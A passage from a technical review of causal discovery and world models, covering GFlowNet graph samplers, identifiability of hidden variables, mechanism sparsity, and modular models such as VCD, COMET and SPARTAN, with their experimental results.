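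Deleu and colleagues found that training gets harder as the dataset grows. With many records, adding one arrow can change a graph's posterior probability by an enormous factor, and the network has to match these large differences. The method therefore works best when data are scarce, which is also when uncertainty about the graph matters most.

### Sampling the mechanisms along with the graph

DAG-GFlowNet needs the marginal likelihood of each graph, and a simple formula exists only for certain kinds of mechanism, such as probability tables or linear rules with Gaussian noise. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, remove this restriction by sampling the parameters too. Their system, JSP-GFN, first builds a graph arrow by arrow. When it stops, it draws the parameters θ of each mechanism from a bell curve whose centre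 and width depend on the graph. The reward becomes

R(G, θ) = P(data | θ, G) · P(θ | G) · P(G)

This requires no averaging over parameters, so the mechanisms can be neural networks. The training condition has the same form, but the probability of drawing θ replaces the probability of stopping. Each training step can also use a small batch of records instead of the whole dataset.

On five-variable problems with known answers, JSP-GFN's arrow probabilities had a typical error of 0.02, compared with 0.22 for the best rival and 0.36 for two MCMC methods. Five variables allow only 29,281 graphs, so an error of 0.36 suggests that the MCMC runs were far from converged, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well MCMC can do. With 20 variables, JSP-GFN predicted new data better than every rival when the mechanisms were linear, and about as well as the others when the mechanisms were small neural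 networks.

The largest test covered 61 genes, with 2,628 measurements. JSP-GFN's prediction error (the negative log-likelihood of unseen data) was about a quarter of the best MCMC result. On 4,200 protein measurements, MCMC did slightly better, and JSP-GFN underestimated the probabilities of the graphs it sampled. This mismatch shrank when Deleu and colleagues trained it on 100 of the measurements, which fits the earlier finding about large datasets.

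### Choosing the next experiment

A posterior over graphs also indicates which experiment would be most useful. Bengio and Hu propose gathering data where uncertainty is high and mention automated experimental design as a use. The relevant uncertainty is disagreement between the graphs, which isn't the same as an unpredictable outcome. The usual measure is the expected information gain of an experiment a:

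gain(a) = H(graph | data) − average over outcomes y of H(graph | data, a, y)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If we ignore the 3% chance that the laptop depends on neither server, the two remaining graphs each have a probability of 50%, and H is 1 bit. Rebooting both servers would give the laptop a 75% chance of working under either graph. The outcome is uncertain, but it can't help us tell the graphs apart, so the gain is zero.

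Rebooting only the file server is better. If the laptop then works, the probability of the file-server graph rises to 75%. If it doesn't, the probability of the print-server graph rises to 75%. Either way, the entropy H falls from 1 bit to 0.81. Repeated trials can provide stronger evidence. If the laptop works in four of five independent trials, the odds are 27 to 1 that it depends on the file server.

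With more variables, a program can use sampled graphs in place of the full posterior. It simulates each candidate experiment under each sampled graph and picks the one whose results best distinguish the graphs. For the chain X → Y → W, its reversal and the fork, it would pick an intervention on Y. This works only if the samples include all the plausible graphs. If a sampler returns two graphs when the posterior contains hundreds, those two will share most of their arrows, and the program will skip experiments that could have shown those arrows to be wrong.

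The same samples can guide what to ask people. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses people's judgements to refine a set of graphs. It reports that starting from DAG-GFlowNet's samples on the protein data reduced both the remaining uncertainty and the number of wrong arrows.

### Larger problems since 2025

Nikzad and colleagues improved the random walk instead of replacing it. Their program, Gibby, randomly draws how many proposals in a row the walk would reject and skips them rather than simulating each one. This made it about 200 times faster on the 441-variable benchmark. Gibby also uses larger moves that redraw a variable's whole set of parents at once. On a network of over 200 variables, five separate runs behaved similarly, while runs of an established rival often got stuck around different graphs.

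They also tested DAG-GFlowNet, using its default settings and 1,000 records. Its best runs gave good arrow probabilities on a benchmark with 8 variables but not on one with 11. With 17 or more, the program made no progress in 12 hours. This may be a software fault, since Deleu and colleagues had handled 50 variables. These are a competitor's tests, and better settings might have helped. But the poor accuracy fits Deleu and colleagues' own warning about large datasets, since the tests used ten times as many records as most of their simulations.

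GFlowNet research has mostly used small graphs. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* tests a newer training method on graphs of 5, 10 and 15 variables. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, checks its graph samples against exact posteriors on datasets of 100 records.

Variational methods have handled larger graphs. They choose a family of distributions that is easy to sample from and adjust its parameters to bring it close to the posterior. Many of them treat arrows as independent, which fails even in the office example. The posterior gives a 97% probability to exactly one of the two servers' arrows, but if each arrow had an independent 48.5% chance, about half the samples would contain both or neither. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) models the dependence between arrows to avoid such errors and reports results competitive with five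 other Bayesian methods.

*Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Bayesian test here, with 1,000 genes measured in about 31,000 cells. Its method, ABCDEFG, routes all influence between genes through a few hubs. With 10 hubs, there are 10,000 possible connections instead of 999,000 possible direct arrows between genes. Within each sampled graph, the hubs have a fixed order and every gene has a place in it, so loops can't form.

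| Method | How it samples graphs | Largest posterior test |
|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet (2022) | Adds one arrow at a time | 50 variables |
| JSP-GFN (2023) | Adds arrows, then draws parameters | 61 variables |
| Gibby (2025) | Random walk with larger moves | Over 200 variables |
| ABCDEFG (2026) | Connects variables through hubs | 1,000 variables |

A large graph isn't necessarily accurate, though. The cells in Gu and colleagues' data had received various growth factors, and ABCDEFG found 33% to 38% of the known links from growth factors to genes, compared with 20% for random graphs of the same density. Not all the true links are known, so we can't tell what share of the links it found are false. Gu and colleagues compared ABCDEFG directly with other Bayesian methods only on 16 variables. It was clearly ahead when the mechanisms were linear and there were no correlations between arrows,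 but with nonlinear mechanisms its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The method also makes a strong assumption that there are hubs, which is plausible for groups of genes that act together but not for every system.

Zinage connects this work to Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would need to know how uncertain its causal theories are. In their 2025 proposal for it, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers had tried these sampling methods only on short, domain-specific theories. A graph of 1,000 genes is not a short theory, but it still covers one domain, and the scientists chose its variables before the search began.

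## Finding the variables that mechanisms act on

Every method described so far starts from a list of variables, such as rain and wet grass or the activity of named genes, but a robot with a camera has no such list. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) studies physical systems through colour video frames of 128 by 128 pixels. Each frame is 49,152 numbers, none of which is the position of an object.

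Pixels make poor variables for mechanisms. When a white ball rolls across a dark table, a pixel turns white if the ball is about to reach it. The pixel's parents are all the pixels from which a ball could arrive within one step, and its rule has to compute the ball's speed and direction from their pattern. The ball follows a much simpler rule: its next position is its present position plus the distance it covers in one step. Words have a similar problem, since "the lawn is soaked" and "the grass hasn't dried" describe the same variable but share almost no words.

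So a learner has to find the variables and the mechanisms together. This raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and assumptions are enough to determine the true variables.

### Two descriptions that fit equally well

Take a system with two hidden variables, a and b, that evolve separately:

a′ = 0.9a + noise
b′ = 0.5b + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A learner sees only images, which depend on a and b. It trains a decoder, a network that turns hidden variables into images.

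Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the variables become u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Substituting gives

u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v + noise
v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v + noise

where 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.2 is half their difference. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it looks the same from every angle, so the new noise terms are also independent and equally wide. If the decoder can be any smooth function, it can undo the rotation before drawing the image. The two models then give every possible video exactly the same probability. But the first needs two links from present to next values, and the second needs four.

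A prior that penalises links would choose the first model. With 1,000 steps of data, BIC favours it by about 1,000 to 1, because the second, rotated model has two extra coefficients. A prior that rewards reuse might not choose the first model, because the rotated model applies one rule twice (0.7 times a variable's own value plus 0.2 times the other's) and so also needs only two distinct coefficients.

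### Why independence is not enough

Before researchers used links over time, they mostly looked for hidden variables that were statistically independent of one another. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independence alone isn't enough to find them. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every variable into every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the original variables can't be distinguished from the mixed ones even with unlimited data.

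If two independent variables follow bell curves of equal width, rotating them is such a transformation. For variables with other distributions, one can stretch each variable until both follow the same bell curve, rotate them, and then undo the stretching.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images might have structure that leads a learning method to the right variables anyway. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven collections of simple images, with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. Each method compresses an image into ten numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The researchers then measured how well each model had separated known properties such as shape and position.

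The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with poor settings and a good seed often beat one with good settings and a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues could not find a way to pick the good runs without knowing the true properties. When they chose settings on one collection and applied them to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59% of the time.

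*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that such learning needs assumptions about both the method and the data. The theorem still allows several, including assumptions about how the variables change over time.

### What counts as recovery

No method can recover the name or unit of a hidden variable from images alone. In the theorems that follow, a model recovers the variables if each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, in any order. The weaker version of this definition lets the learned variable be any smooth, reversible function of the true one, and the stronger version allows only a change of scale and a shift.

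Suppose one of the true variables is a temperature T. Under the stronger version, the model's second variable might be T with its sign flipped and in an unknown unit. Under the weaker version, the model might instead learn the exponential of T. Either version is enough to determine which variables influence which, but the form of a mechanism can change. For example, if T halves at each step, its exponential is replaced by its square root.

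Researchers usually measure recovery by pairing each learned variable with a different true one, choosing the pairing with the highest average absolute correlation. That average is the score, and it equals 1 when the true variables are recovered perfectly up to scale. In the rotation example, u and v score about 0.67 even though each mixes both true variables, so a middling score is weak evidence of recovery.

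### Sparse links over time

In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem that supports the preference for few links. Their model learns a decoder, the mechanisms and the causal graph together, with a penalty on every link in the graph.

The first of the proof's two stages assumes that the hidden variables have Gaussian noise of fixed width, and that their expected next values vary in every direction as the present state varies. Any two models that fit the videos equally well then have the same hidden variables, up to a linear mixing and a shift. The rotation example meets both assumptions, so the order of the frames already rules out all the nonlinear mixings that independence alone allows.

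The second stage uses the number of links to remove the linear mixing. It needs a condition on the true graph, which Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate with a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball. The tree influences the robot and the ball, since both can bump into it. The robot influences the ball by kicking it. Each object's position also influences its own next position. For each variable, some combination of parent sets and child sets must have only that variable in common:

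- The tree is the only parent of the tree.
- The robot is the only variable that is both a parent and a child of the robot.
- The ball is the only child of the ball.

More generally, the condition holds if every variable influences itself and no two variables influence each other directly. Two balls that push each other don't meet the condition on their own.

The second stage also requires the dynamics to vary enough from state to state. How strongly each variable's next value responds to each present value can be written as a table, and this table must take at least as many independent forms across states as the graph has links. In the rotation example the rules are linear, so the table is the same in every state and the theorem doesn't apply.

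Two adjoining rooms show why the requirement matters. Let u and v be their temperatures relative to the outdoors. The rooms exchange heat, so each room's later temperature depends on the current temperatures of both, which takes four links. The variables a and b are, up to scale, the average and the difference of u and v. They evolve separately, so they need only two links. A learner that minimises links would therefore choose the average and the difference, even though the heater and the window each act on one room.

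This can't happen if the table varies enough. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every model that fits equally well contains at least the links of the true graph, up to a reordering of the variables. They conjecture that realistic dynamics are complex enough to meet the condition. But heat flow between rooms is close to linear, so the conjecture may not hold for every system.

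In experiments by Lachapelle and colleagues, a randomly chosen neural network turned ten hidden variables into 20 observed numbers. With a suitable penalty on links, their model separated the variables much better than the other methods, most of which recovered them only up to a linear mixing. Without the penalty, it did about as well as the others. They also tested the model on data that violated their assumptions. The penalty still helped, though less, except on a dataset where only links over time were available and the dynamics varied too little.

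An extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), drops the requirement that the noise follow a particular family of distributions. It also allows any graph without links inside a time step. If the graph isn't sparse enough to separate all the variables, the theory predicts which ones will stay mixed.

Both versions assume that, apart from noise, an image fully determines the hidden variables. This assumption fails when the ball rolls behind the tree. It also rules out velocity as a variable, because a single frame doesn't show it, though a mechanism can use several earlier positions instead.

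### Actions and changed environments

Actions can separate variables that links over time leave mixed. Suppose the two rooms have n controls, such as heaters and fans, each acting on one room. Each control needs one link if the variables are the room temperatures, but two if they are the average and the difference. In total, the room temperatures need 4 + n links, and the average and difference need 2 + 2n. The average and difference therefore give the sparser model with one control, the two models are equally sparse with two, and the room temperatures give the sparser model with three or more.

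Variables can be separated even when each action affects more than one of them. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three variables and three actions, each of which affects a different pair. Any two actions share exactly one variable, and this is enough to separate all three variables, even if the learner isn't told which ones each action affects. When the actions are interventions with unknown targets, assuming that each has few targets means applying the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to hidden variables.

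Data from several environments help in the same way. If someone leaves a window open in the first room, only that room's mechanism changes. If the variables are instead the average and the difference, both mechanisms change, and the two variables start to influence each other.

*Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) presents VCD, a world model built on this idea. VCD learns from one undisturbed environment and several altered ones. Each hidden variable has its own small network. One set of switches selects the network's inputs, and another sets whether each environment uses the shared mechanism or a special one. Training rewards a good fit to the images and applies the same penalties on links and changed mechanisms as causal discovery with known variables. Here the penalties also shape the encoder, which turns images into hidden variables. Lei and colleagues report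 that in simulated environments, including some observed as images, VCD found the causal variables and a consistent graph, and could adapt to a new environment by relearning only the mechanisms that had changed. The method assumes that the altered environments keep the same graph and that the camera works the same way in all of them.

### Object slots

A more common approach is to assume that the world consists of objects. A slot-based model describes an image with a small set of slots, each of which is a list of numbers that describes one object.

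Slot Attention, a method from 2020, fills the slots by making them compete for parts of the image. The slots start with random values. Each image location divides its attention among them in shares that sum to one, so one slot's share can grow only if the others' total share shrinks. Each slot then updates its values, giving more weight to locations where its share is larger. After a few rounds, the slots tend to settle on different objects. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, and the whole system is trained without labels to reduce the error in the result.

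Redrawing images has a cost, since a small ball may matter a lot for what happens next but covers few pixels. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (2019) avoids it. Its model, C-SWM, also learns how objects influence one another. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into K slots, z₁ to z_K.
2. One small network takes each ordered pair of slots and computes the influence of the first on the second.
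3. Another network takes a slot, the action and the sum of the influences on that slot, and predicts the change in the slot.
4. Training moves the predicted slots towards the encoding of the actual next image.

Step 4 has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same slots, so every prediction is perfect. C-SWM therefore also pushes the encodings of unrelated images apart, which makes it contrastive.

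The model uses the same two small networks for all objects, so with five objects it applies the pair mechanism 20 times, once for each ordered pair. But it computes an influence for every pair, even when the objects don't interact, so its graph has no missing arrows. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) keeps this design and uses Slot Attention to find the objects. SPARTAN, COMET and C-JEPA, which learn more about how objects interact, also build on slots.

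Posner and colleagues argue that object slots "are not yet explanatory variables", because the right unit may be a part of an object or a property such as its mass. In billiards, a ball is a sensible unit, but its slot may mix position, speed and colour, as u and v mix a and b. The graph then shows that one ball influenced another, but not that speed mattered and colour didn't. Other variables don't belong to any object. In the lawn example, the grass might get a slot, but the chance of dew would not. Posner and colleagues conclude that a learner has to choose its units while it learns the dynamics, by finding units that allow simple and reusable mechanisms.

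### Recovering the parameters of the dynamics

Some of the most useful variables cannot be read from a single state. A ball's mass, for example, shows only in how the ball moves when something hits it. DIDS, the method in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, looks for such parameters, which stay fixed within a recording but differ between recordings.

An encoder reads a whole trajectory and compresses it into a few numbers. A decoder must then reproduce the trajectory one step at a time from these numbers and the starting state. Training searches for the decoder with the fewest links from these numbers to the state variables, subject to a limit on the combined loss, which includes the prediction error. If two parameters each affect only one state variable, and not the same one, a model that stores their half-sum and half-difference needs four links instead of two, as in the rotation example.

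The theorem guarantees that a parameter is recoverable if no other parameter in the true graph influences everything that it influences. Four masses joined by six springs, one for each pair, meet this condition because no two springs connect the same pair of masses.

Colliding balls with different masses don't meet this condition if one fixed graph covers every moment, because every mass can eventually affect every ball. They do meet it if each kind of moment has its own graph. When balls 1 and 2 collide, both masses affect both balls, so that collision can't separate the two masses. When balls 1 and 3 collide, only masses 1 and 3 matter. Mass 1 is the only mass involved in both kinds of collision, so the two kinds together can identify it, though neither can alone.

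The experiments compared a decoder that learns one fixed graph, taken from VCD, with one whose graph depends on the state, taken from *SPARTAN*. Each ran with eight random seeds on four simulated systems:

| Simulated system | One fixed graph | State-dependent graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two damped particles, one on a spring | Recovered | Recovered |
| Four masses joined by six springs | Recovered | Recovered |
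| One particle on a spring that can go slack | Partly recovered | Recovered |
| Five colliding balls | Not recovered | Recovered |

In the first two systems, both decoders scored close to 1 on the correlation measure. An ordinary network without a penalty on links scored lower and varied more between runs. An ordinary transformer, also without this penalty, did well only on the colliding balls.

All the models reproduced the trajectories about equally well, so prediction error couldn't be used to tell which of them had found the real parameters. The models differed in how they responded when someone changed a learned parameter. In the first system, raising one of the parameters DIDS had learned weakened the spring without affecting the untethered particle. Changing a parameter in the ordinary network's model altered the motion of everything at once.

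DIDS has an easier task than a robot with a camera because it receives positions and velocities directly rather than as video. It also must be given the number of parameters in advance. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether recovering the parameters improves performance on later tasks.

### Beyond simulated scenes

The theory is closer to real video than the experiments are. *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a video-generating model can separate what stays constant in a clip from what changes, and can recover each changing factor separately. The model recovers the constant factors only as a block, so they may remain mixed together.

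There is less evidence from real scenes. Posner and colleagues judge that methods with guarantees of finding the causal variables have succeeded mostly on synthetic benchmarks, because each is limited to settings that fit its theory. Slot methods scale better but lack comparable guarantees that their slots are causal variables.

Real video is easier to handle when a person supplies the form of the mechanism. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (2026) describes a 2025 method in which a physicist supplies the variables and the equation of motion, and the learner estimates only the constants, without predicting any frames. It also describes Delfys75, a collection of real videos for testing the method.

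Even then, a number that behaves like a physical constant may not equal that constant. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* warns that a sparse representation isn't necessarily calibrated. For example, a video of a falling ball gives the ball's acceleration in pixels per frame squared. Converting this to metres per second squared requires the frame rate and a known length in the scene.

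## Neural world models built from separate modules

Once a learner has good variables, it still has to learn a rule for each. Since 2019, researchers have built several neural world models whose parts are meant to act as mechanisms. Ordinary training rarely produces such parts. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. If the network has to follow k unrelated processes and keep them apart, a fraction (k − 1)/k of the connections within its memory must be exactly zero. For six processes that is 83%, and gradient descent seldom makes a weight exactly zero. Designers therefore have to add some pressure towards separation.

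### Competing for the input

Goyal and colleagues divide the memory into modules, usually five or six, and give each its own weights. The modules share information by attention, a method in which a network scores several items for relevance and takes an average weighted by those scores. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every module scores the current input against a blank input.
2. The modules that find the input most relevant, for example four out of six, read it.
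3. Those modules update their memories by their own rules, while the others leave theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules.

Modules compete for a limited number of places in the second stage, so one that responds a little to everything will tend to lose its place to one that responds strongly to the current input. The output can be a prediction of the next frame or a choice of action.

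In one test, the network reads a short string of characters followed by a long run of blanks, and then has to reproduce the string. The run was 50 steps long in training. When Goyal and colleagues lengthened it to 200, the modular network still had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer (a network built from layers of attention) and at least 3.56 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Different modules were active during the blanks than during the string, so the extra 150 blanks did little to disturb the stored characters.

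Results on handwritten digits were less clear-cut. The network read each image pixel by pixel, and was trained on images 14 pixels wide and tested on larger ones. On images 19 pixels wide, it classified 73% correctly with four of its six modules active, compared with 52% for the transformer. With five active it got only 43% right, and with all six, 56%. The benefit therefore depended on how many modules could be active, which the designer has to choose.

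Goyal and colleagues also trained the network to predict videos of four bouncing balls and tested it on videos of six to eight. It predicted better than an LSTM, even when they doubled the LSTM's size. Replacing the LSTM in a game-playing agent with the modular network improved overall scores on the Atari games.

These experiments measured performance under changed conditions. They didn't test whether any module matched a mechanism in the world, and the network doesn't output a causal graph. Each module combines a memory with a rule, so a rule that one module learns while following a ball isn't automatically available to a module following another ball. Later systems mostly separate the rules from the objects they apply to.

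### A graph with replaceable mechanisms

VCD, the world model with one small network per hidden variable, does produce a graph from its recordings of normal and altered environments. While it trains, each possible link from variable i to variable j has a probability σ(αᵢⱼ), and mechanism i has a probability σ(βₖᵢ) of having changed in environment k. For each recording, the program draws a graph and a list of changes from these probabilities and uses them to make predictions. Training maximises

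Σₖ E[ log p(imagesₖ | z) − KL(q ‖ pₖ) ] − λ_G · Σ σ(αᵢⱼ) − λ_I · Σ σ(βₖᵢ)

where E is the average over the drawn graphs and changes, and the terms in the brackets add up over time steps.

- The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the images from the hidden variables z.
- In the second term, q is the encoder's estimate of the hidden variables from the current image, and pₖ is the mechanisms' prediction of the same variables from the previous step. The KL divergence measures the gap between the two. It penalises mechanisms that predict badly, and also encoders that produce variables which are hard to predict.
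- The third term is a penalty on the expected number of links.
- The last term is a penalty on the expected number of changed mechanisms.

The first two terms together give a lower bound on the log probability of the images. Training therefore keeps a link only if it raises this bound by more than the penalty for including it. Since the links have independent probabilities, VCD can't represent the kind of either-or uncertainty that arose with the two office servers.

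Lei and colleagues tested VCD on a simulated world of four particles, joined by springs and forces resembling static electricity. The agent can push one of the particles. The altered environments remove or strengthen a spring, change a particle's mass, or confine a particle to a line. Not all of these changes are very sparse, since confining a particle changes the mechanism for one of the eight coordinates, but removing a spring changes four. VCD learned from 2,000 recordings in each of six environments.

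In the easier version, the observations were random linear mixtures of the particles' positions. VCD had 16 hidden variables and two action inputs, so there were 18 × 16 = 288 possible links, and it kept 42. Compared with the true graph, it found 19 correct links, added 8 false ones and missed 7. All seven missing links concerned how the electrical force varies with distance, which has only a small effect on the motion. VCD found every mechanism that had changed and wrongly flagged five others as changed.

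With images as input, VCD kept 73 links, and there was no simple way to match all its variables to the true coordinates. Lei and colleagues inspected the variables by changing one at a time and redrawing the image. Changing one of them moved the blue particle horizontally. In a standard monolithic model that started from the same encoder, changing the corresponding variable also moved the blue particle, but not along either axis. Horizontal and vertical coordinates make the mechanisms simpler here, because a bounce off a side wall reverses only the horizontal motion.

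VCD did not always encode a coordinate in a single variable. When Lei and colleagues removed the spring between the yellow and green particles, VCD identified eight hidden variables as changed. Five of them encoded the positions of those two particles, which have only four coordinates, because VCD had spread the yellow particle's two coordinates over three variables. The model has twice as many hidden variables as the world has coordinates, and the penalties don't force it to encode each coordinate in only one.

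Lei and colleagues compared VCD's predictions with two versions of the monolithic model, one shared across all environments and one trained separately for each. With mixed positions, VCD predicted about as well as the separate models and better than the shared one, which learned only the average behaviour. With images, VCD predicted better than both.

They then confined a particle to horizontal motion, a change absent from the training environments. With mixed positions, VCD needed only one recording to narrow the change down to a single hidden variable, which encoded the particle's vertical coordinate. It also predicted much better than the monolithic models when recordings were few. These results are expected under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which the environments were built to satisfy.

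### Competing to explain each object

VCD attaches each mechanism to one variable, so it would learn the same spring law separately for every particle. COMET, the model that Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024) present in *Compete and Compose*, learns a shared library of mechanisms instead. It takes recordings from several environments, with each object already separated from the rest of the image. Each mechanism is a small network that takes an object i and one other object j, called the context, and predicts how i changes.

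In the competition phase, COMET tries every mechanism m with every possible context j and keeps the best prediction:

loss = Σᵢ min₍ₘ,ⱼ₎ distance( zᵢ + Δzᵢ(m, j), zᵢ′ )

Here zᵢ is the object's present encoding, Δzᵢ(m, j) is the predicted change and zᵢ′ is the actual next encoding. With five mechanisms and four possible contexts, there are 20 predictions for each object. Only the winning mechanism learns from the example. If one mechanism is slightly better than the others at predicting repulsion, it wins most of the repulsion examples and so improves further.

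In the composition phase, COMET keeps the mechanisms fixed and learns when to use them in a new environment. It runs the same competition on a few new recordings, labels each state with the winning mechanism and context, and trains a classifier to predict those labels from the state alone.

One set of experiments tested COMET on coloured particles with five kinds of motion: straight lines, repulsion, attraction, springs and spirals. In one training environment, particles of the same colour repelled each other and those of different colours behaved as if joined by springs. The new environment swapped the two rules, so COMET already had both mechanisms and only had to learn when each applied.

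A similar test used a traffic simulation with two cars and a traffic light. In training, either both cars drove at normal speed or both drove slowly. In the new environment only the orange car was slow, so the blue car sometimes had to brake behind it. COMET used the same mechanism for the orange car's slow driving and for the blue car slowing down as it approached a red light.

The winning mechanisms largely matched the true kinds of interaction, although COMET was trained without labels for them. The mechanisms of Neural Production Systems, a similar model that chooses mechanisms by attention, did not. Lei and colleagues also tested both models' mechanisms in new environments without retraining, each time picking the mechanism that best fitted the actual next state. COMET's mechanisms had much lower errors. This shows that they were reusable, but a real forecast has to choose among them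 before the next state is available.

When COMET had to select the mechanisms itself, it adapted to the new particle and traffic environments from less data than Neural Production Systems or C-SWM, the slot model that computes an influence for every pair of objects. Reusing mechanisms reduced the data needed in these tests but didn't improve the final predictions, since all three models reached similar errors with enough data.

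COMET did worse than C-SWM on a simulated hockey game. What a player does may depend on the ball, two teammates and an opponent at once, but COMET allows only one context object per step. C-SWM adds up the influences of all the other objects. Allowing COMET more context objects would sharply increase the number of options it has to compare. With ten possible contexts and five mechanisms, it compares 50 options for each object. If the context could be any subset of the ten, it would have to compare 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120.

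### Module collapse

Competition can also concentrate all the learning in one module. Suppose two untrained modules have to learn drifting and bouncing. By chance, module A has an error of 2 on drifting and 3 on bouncing, while module B has errors of 4 and 5. Module A wins both kinds of example, improves on both, and keeps winning. Module B never learns anything, so the model is effectively monolithic.

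Lei and colleagues found that one or two mechanisms in COMET sometimes won nearly all the data. They use a warm start to prevent this, training every mechanism on every example. All the mechanisms become roughly correct before the competition begins, so each has a reasonable chance of becoming the best at something.

Another failure is an arbitrary split, in which each module learns a mixture of several behaviours and the winner flickers from one frame to the next. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues required a mechanism to win over several consecutive steps instead of one. They used 10 steps for the particles, 3 for traffic and 5 for hockey. With these changes, similar mechanisms emerged from different random starts. But because the settings differ, a designer probably needs some idea of how long a mechanism usually stays active. A long window suits a car waiting at a red light better than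 a collision that lasts one step.

The remedies didn't always produce modules with a single behaviour. In hockey, one module represented moving towards the net for attackers and intercepting a shot for defenders. COMET can predict well with such a module because the player's team determines which behaviour applies, but a person who gave the module a single name would misread it.

The designer also has to choose the number of modules, and COMET can't add one later. If the new environment contains an interaction that was absent from training, the composition phase can only pick whichever existing mechanism fits it best, even if the fit is poor.

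### A graph for every moment

SPARTAN replaces VCD's fixed graph with one that depends on the current state, which suits objects that interact only occasionally. It is a transformer that treats each object as a token, or unit of input, and uses attention to pass information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, attention gives every token at least a little weight, so every object can influence every other. Researchers have tried to read a causal graph from these weights by ignoring those below a threshold. But training doesn't penalize irrelevant links, so an object that matters may get less weight than one that doesn't.

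*SPARTAN* puts a switch on each connection between objects. It computes how relevant object j is to object i, converts the result into a probability, and uses it to draw a 0 or a 1. A 0 blocks all information from j to i in that layer. The probabilities depend on the current state, so the graph of connections can change at every time step.

A transformer has several layers, and information can take an indirect route through them. In the video game Pong, the left paddle could read the ball's state in the first layer, and the right paddle could read the left paddle's in the second. The ball would then influence the right paddle without a direct connection. SPARTAN therefore counts routes with the path matrix

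Ā = (A_L + I) · … · (A₂ + I) · (A₁ + I)

where A₁ to A_L hold the switches for the L layers, and I is the identity matrix, which is there because each object also carries its own information forward. The entry Āᵢⱼ is the number of routes from j to i. If it is zero, j can't influence the prediction for i at that moment.

The basic loss is

E[ prediction error + λ · |Ā| ]

where E is the average over the training data, |Ā| is the total number of routes and λ is the price of each one. If λ is too high, the model collapses in its own way by cutting every connection. SPARTAN avoids having to guess the right price by minimising the number of routes while requiring the average error to stay at or below a target τ:

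max over λ > 0, min over the network's weights, of E[|Ā|] + λ · (E[prediction error] − τ)

In this version, λ is the weight on the error. It rises when the error is above a target, set to the error of a fully connected model, so that training concentrates on accuracy. When the error is below the target, λ falls and training removes connections. SPARTAN therefore learns to predict first and prunes afterwards. Sparse attention in language models mostly uses masks that a designer fixes in advance to save computation, rather than learning which connections to remove.

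SPARTAN represents an altered environment with one extra token. A route from this token to an object means that the environment has changed that object's mechanism. The same penalty therefore covers both links and changed mechanisms, whereas VCD penalizes them separately.

The experiments used a version of Pong, real traffic recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo, and CREATE, a physics game with balls, ladders and cannons. The comparison models were an ordinary transformer and a model with one fixed graph, based on VCD's. Graph error is the average number of links that must be added or removed to match the reference graph.

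| Test | SPARTAN | Transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction error** | | | |
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| **Graph error** | | | |
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

Sparsity improved the graphs much more than the predictions. The comparison favored the transformer, because the experimenters used the true graphs to choose its threshold. In Pong, the transformer still had a link from the score to the ball. The fixed-graph model couldn't handle the traffic recordings, because the number of vehicles varies from scene to scene.

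The traffic test is the most realistic of the three but has the weakest evidence. A scene contains roughly 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model predicts one vehicle's path for the next nine seconds. SPARTAN's graph was closer than the transformer's to people's judgements of which vehicles mattered, but it still differed from them by almost seven links. *SPARTAN* describes these judgements as subjective. The experimenters also removed vehicles that people considered irrelevant and measured how much the prediction error changed. The error had changed by 25% to 38% for earlier models, and by 22% after training on specially altered data. For SPARTAN, it changed by less than 22%.

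To adapt to a new environment, SPARTAN keeps its network fixed and searches for an environment token that fits the new recordings. With only five recordings, it had the lowest errors of the three models in both games. When the environment had appeared in training, it often did as well as if it had been given the environment's identity. It could also handle new combinations of changes in Pong, and CREATE scenes with different numbers of objects. It may fail on entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, because there may be no environment token that produces it. An ordinary transformer could eventually learn such behaviour by updating all its weights.

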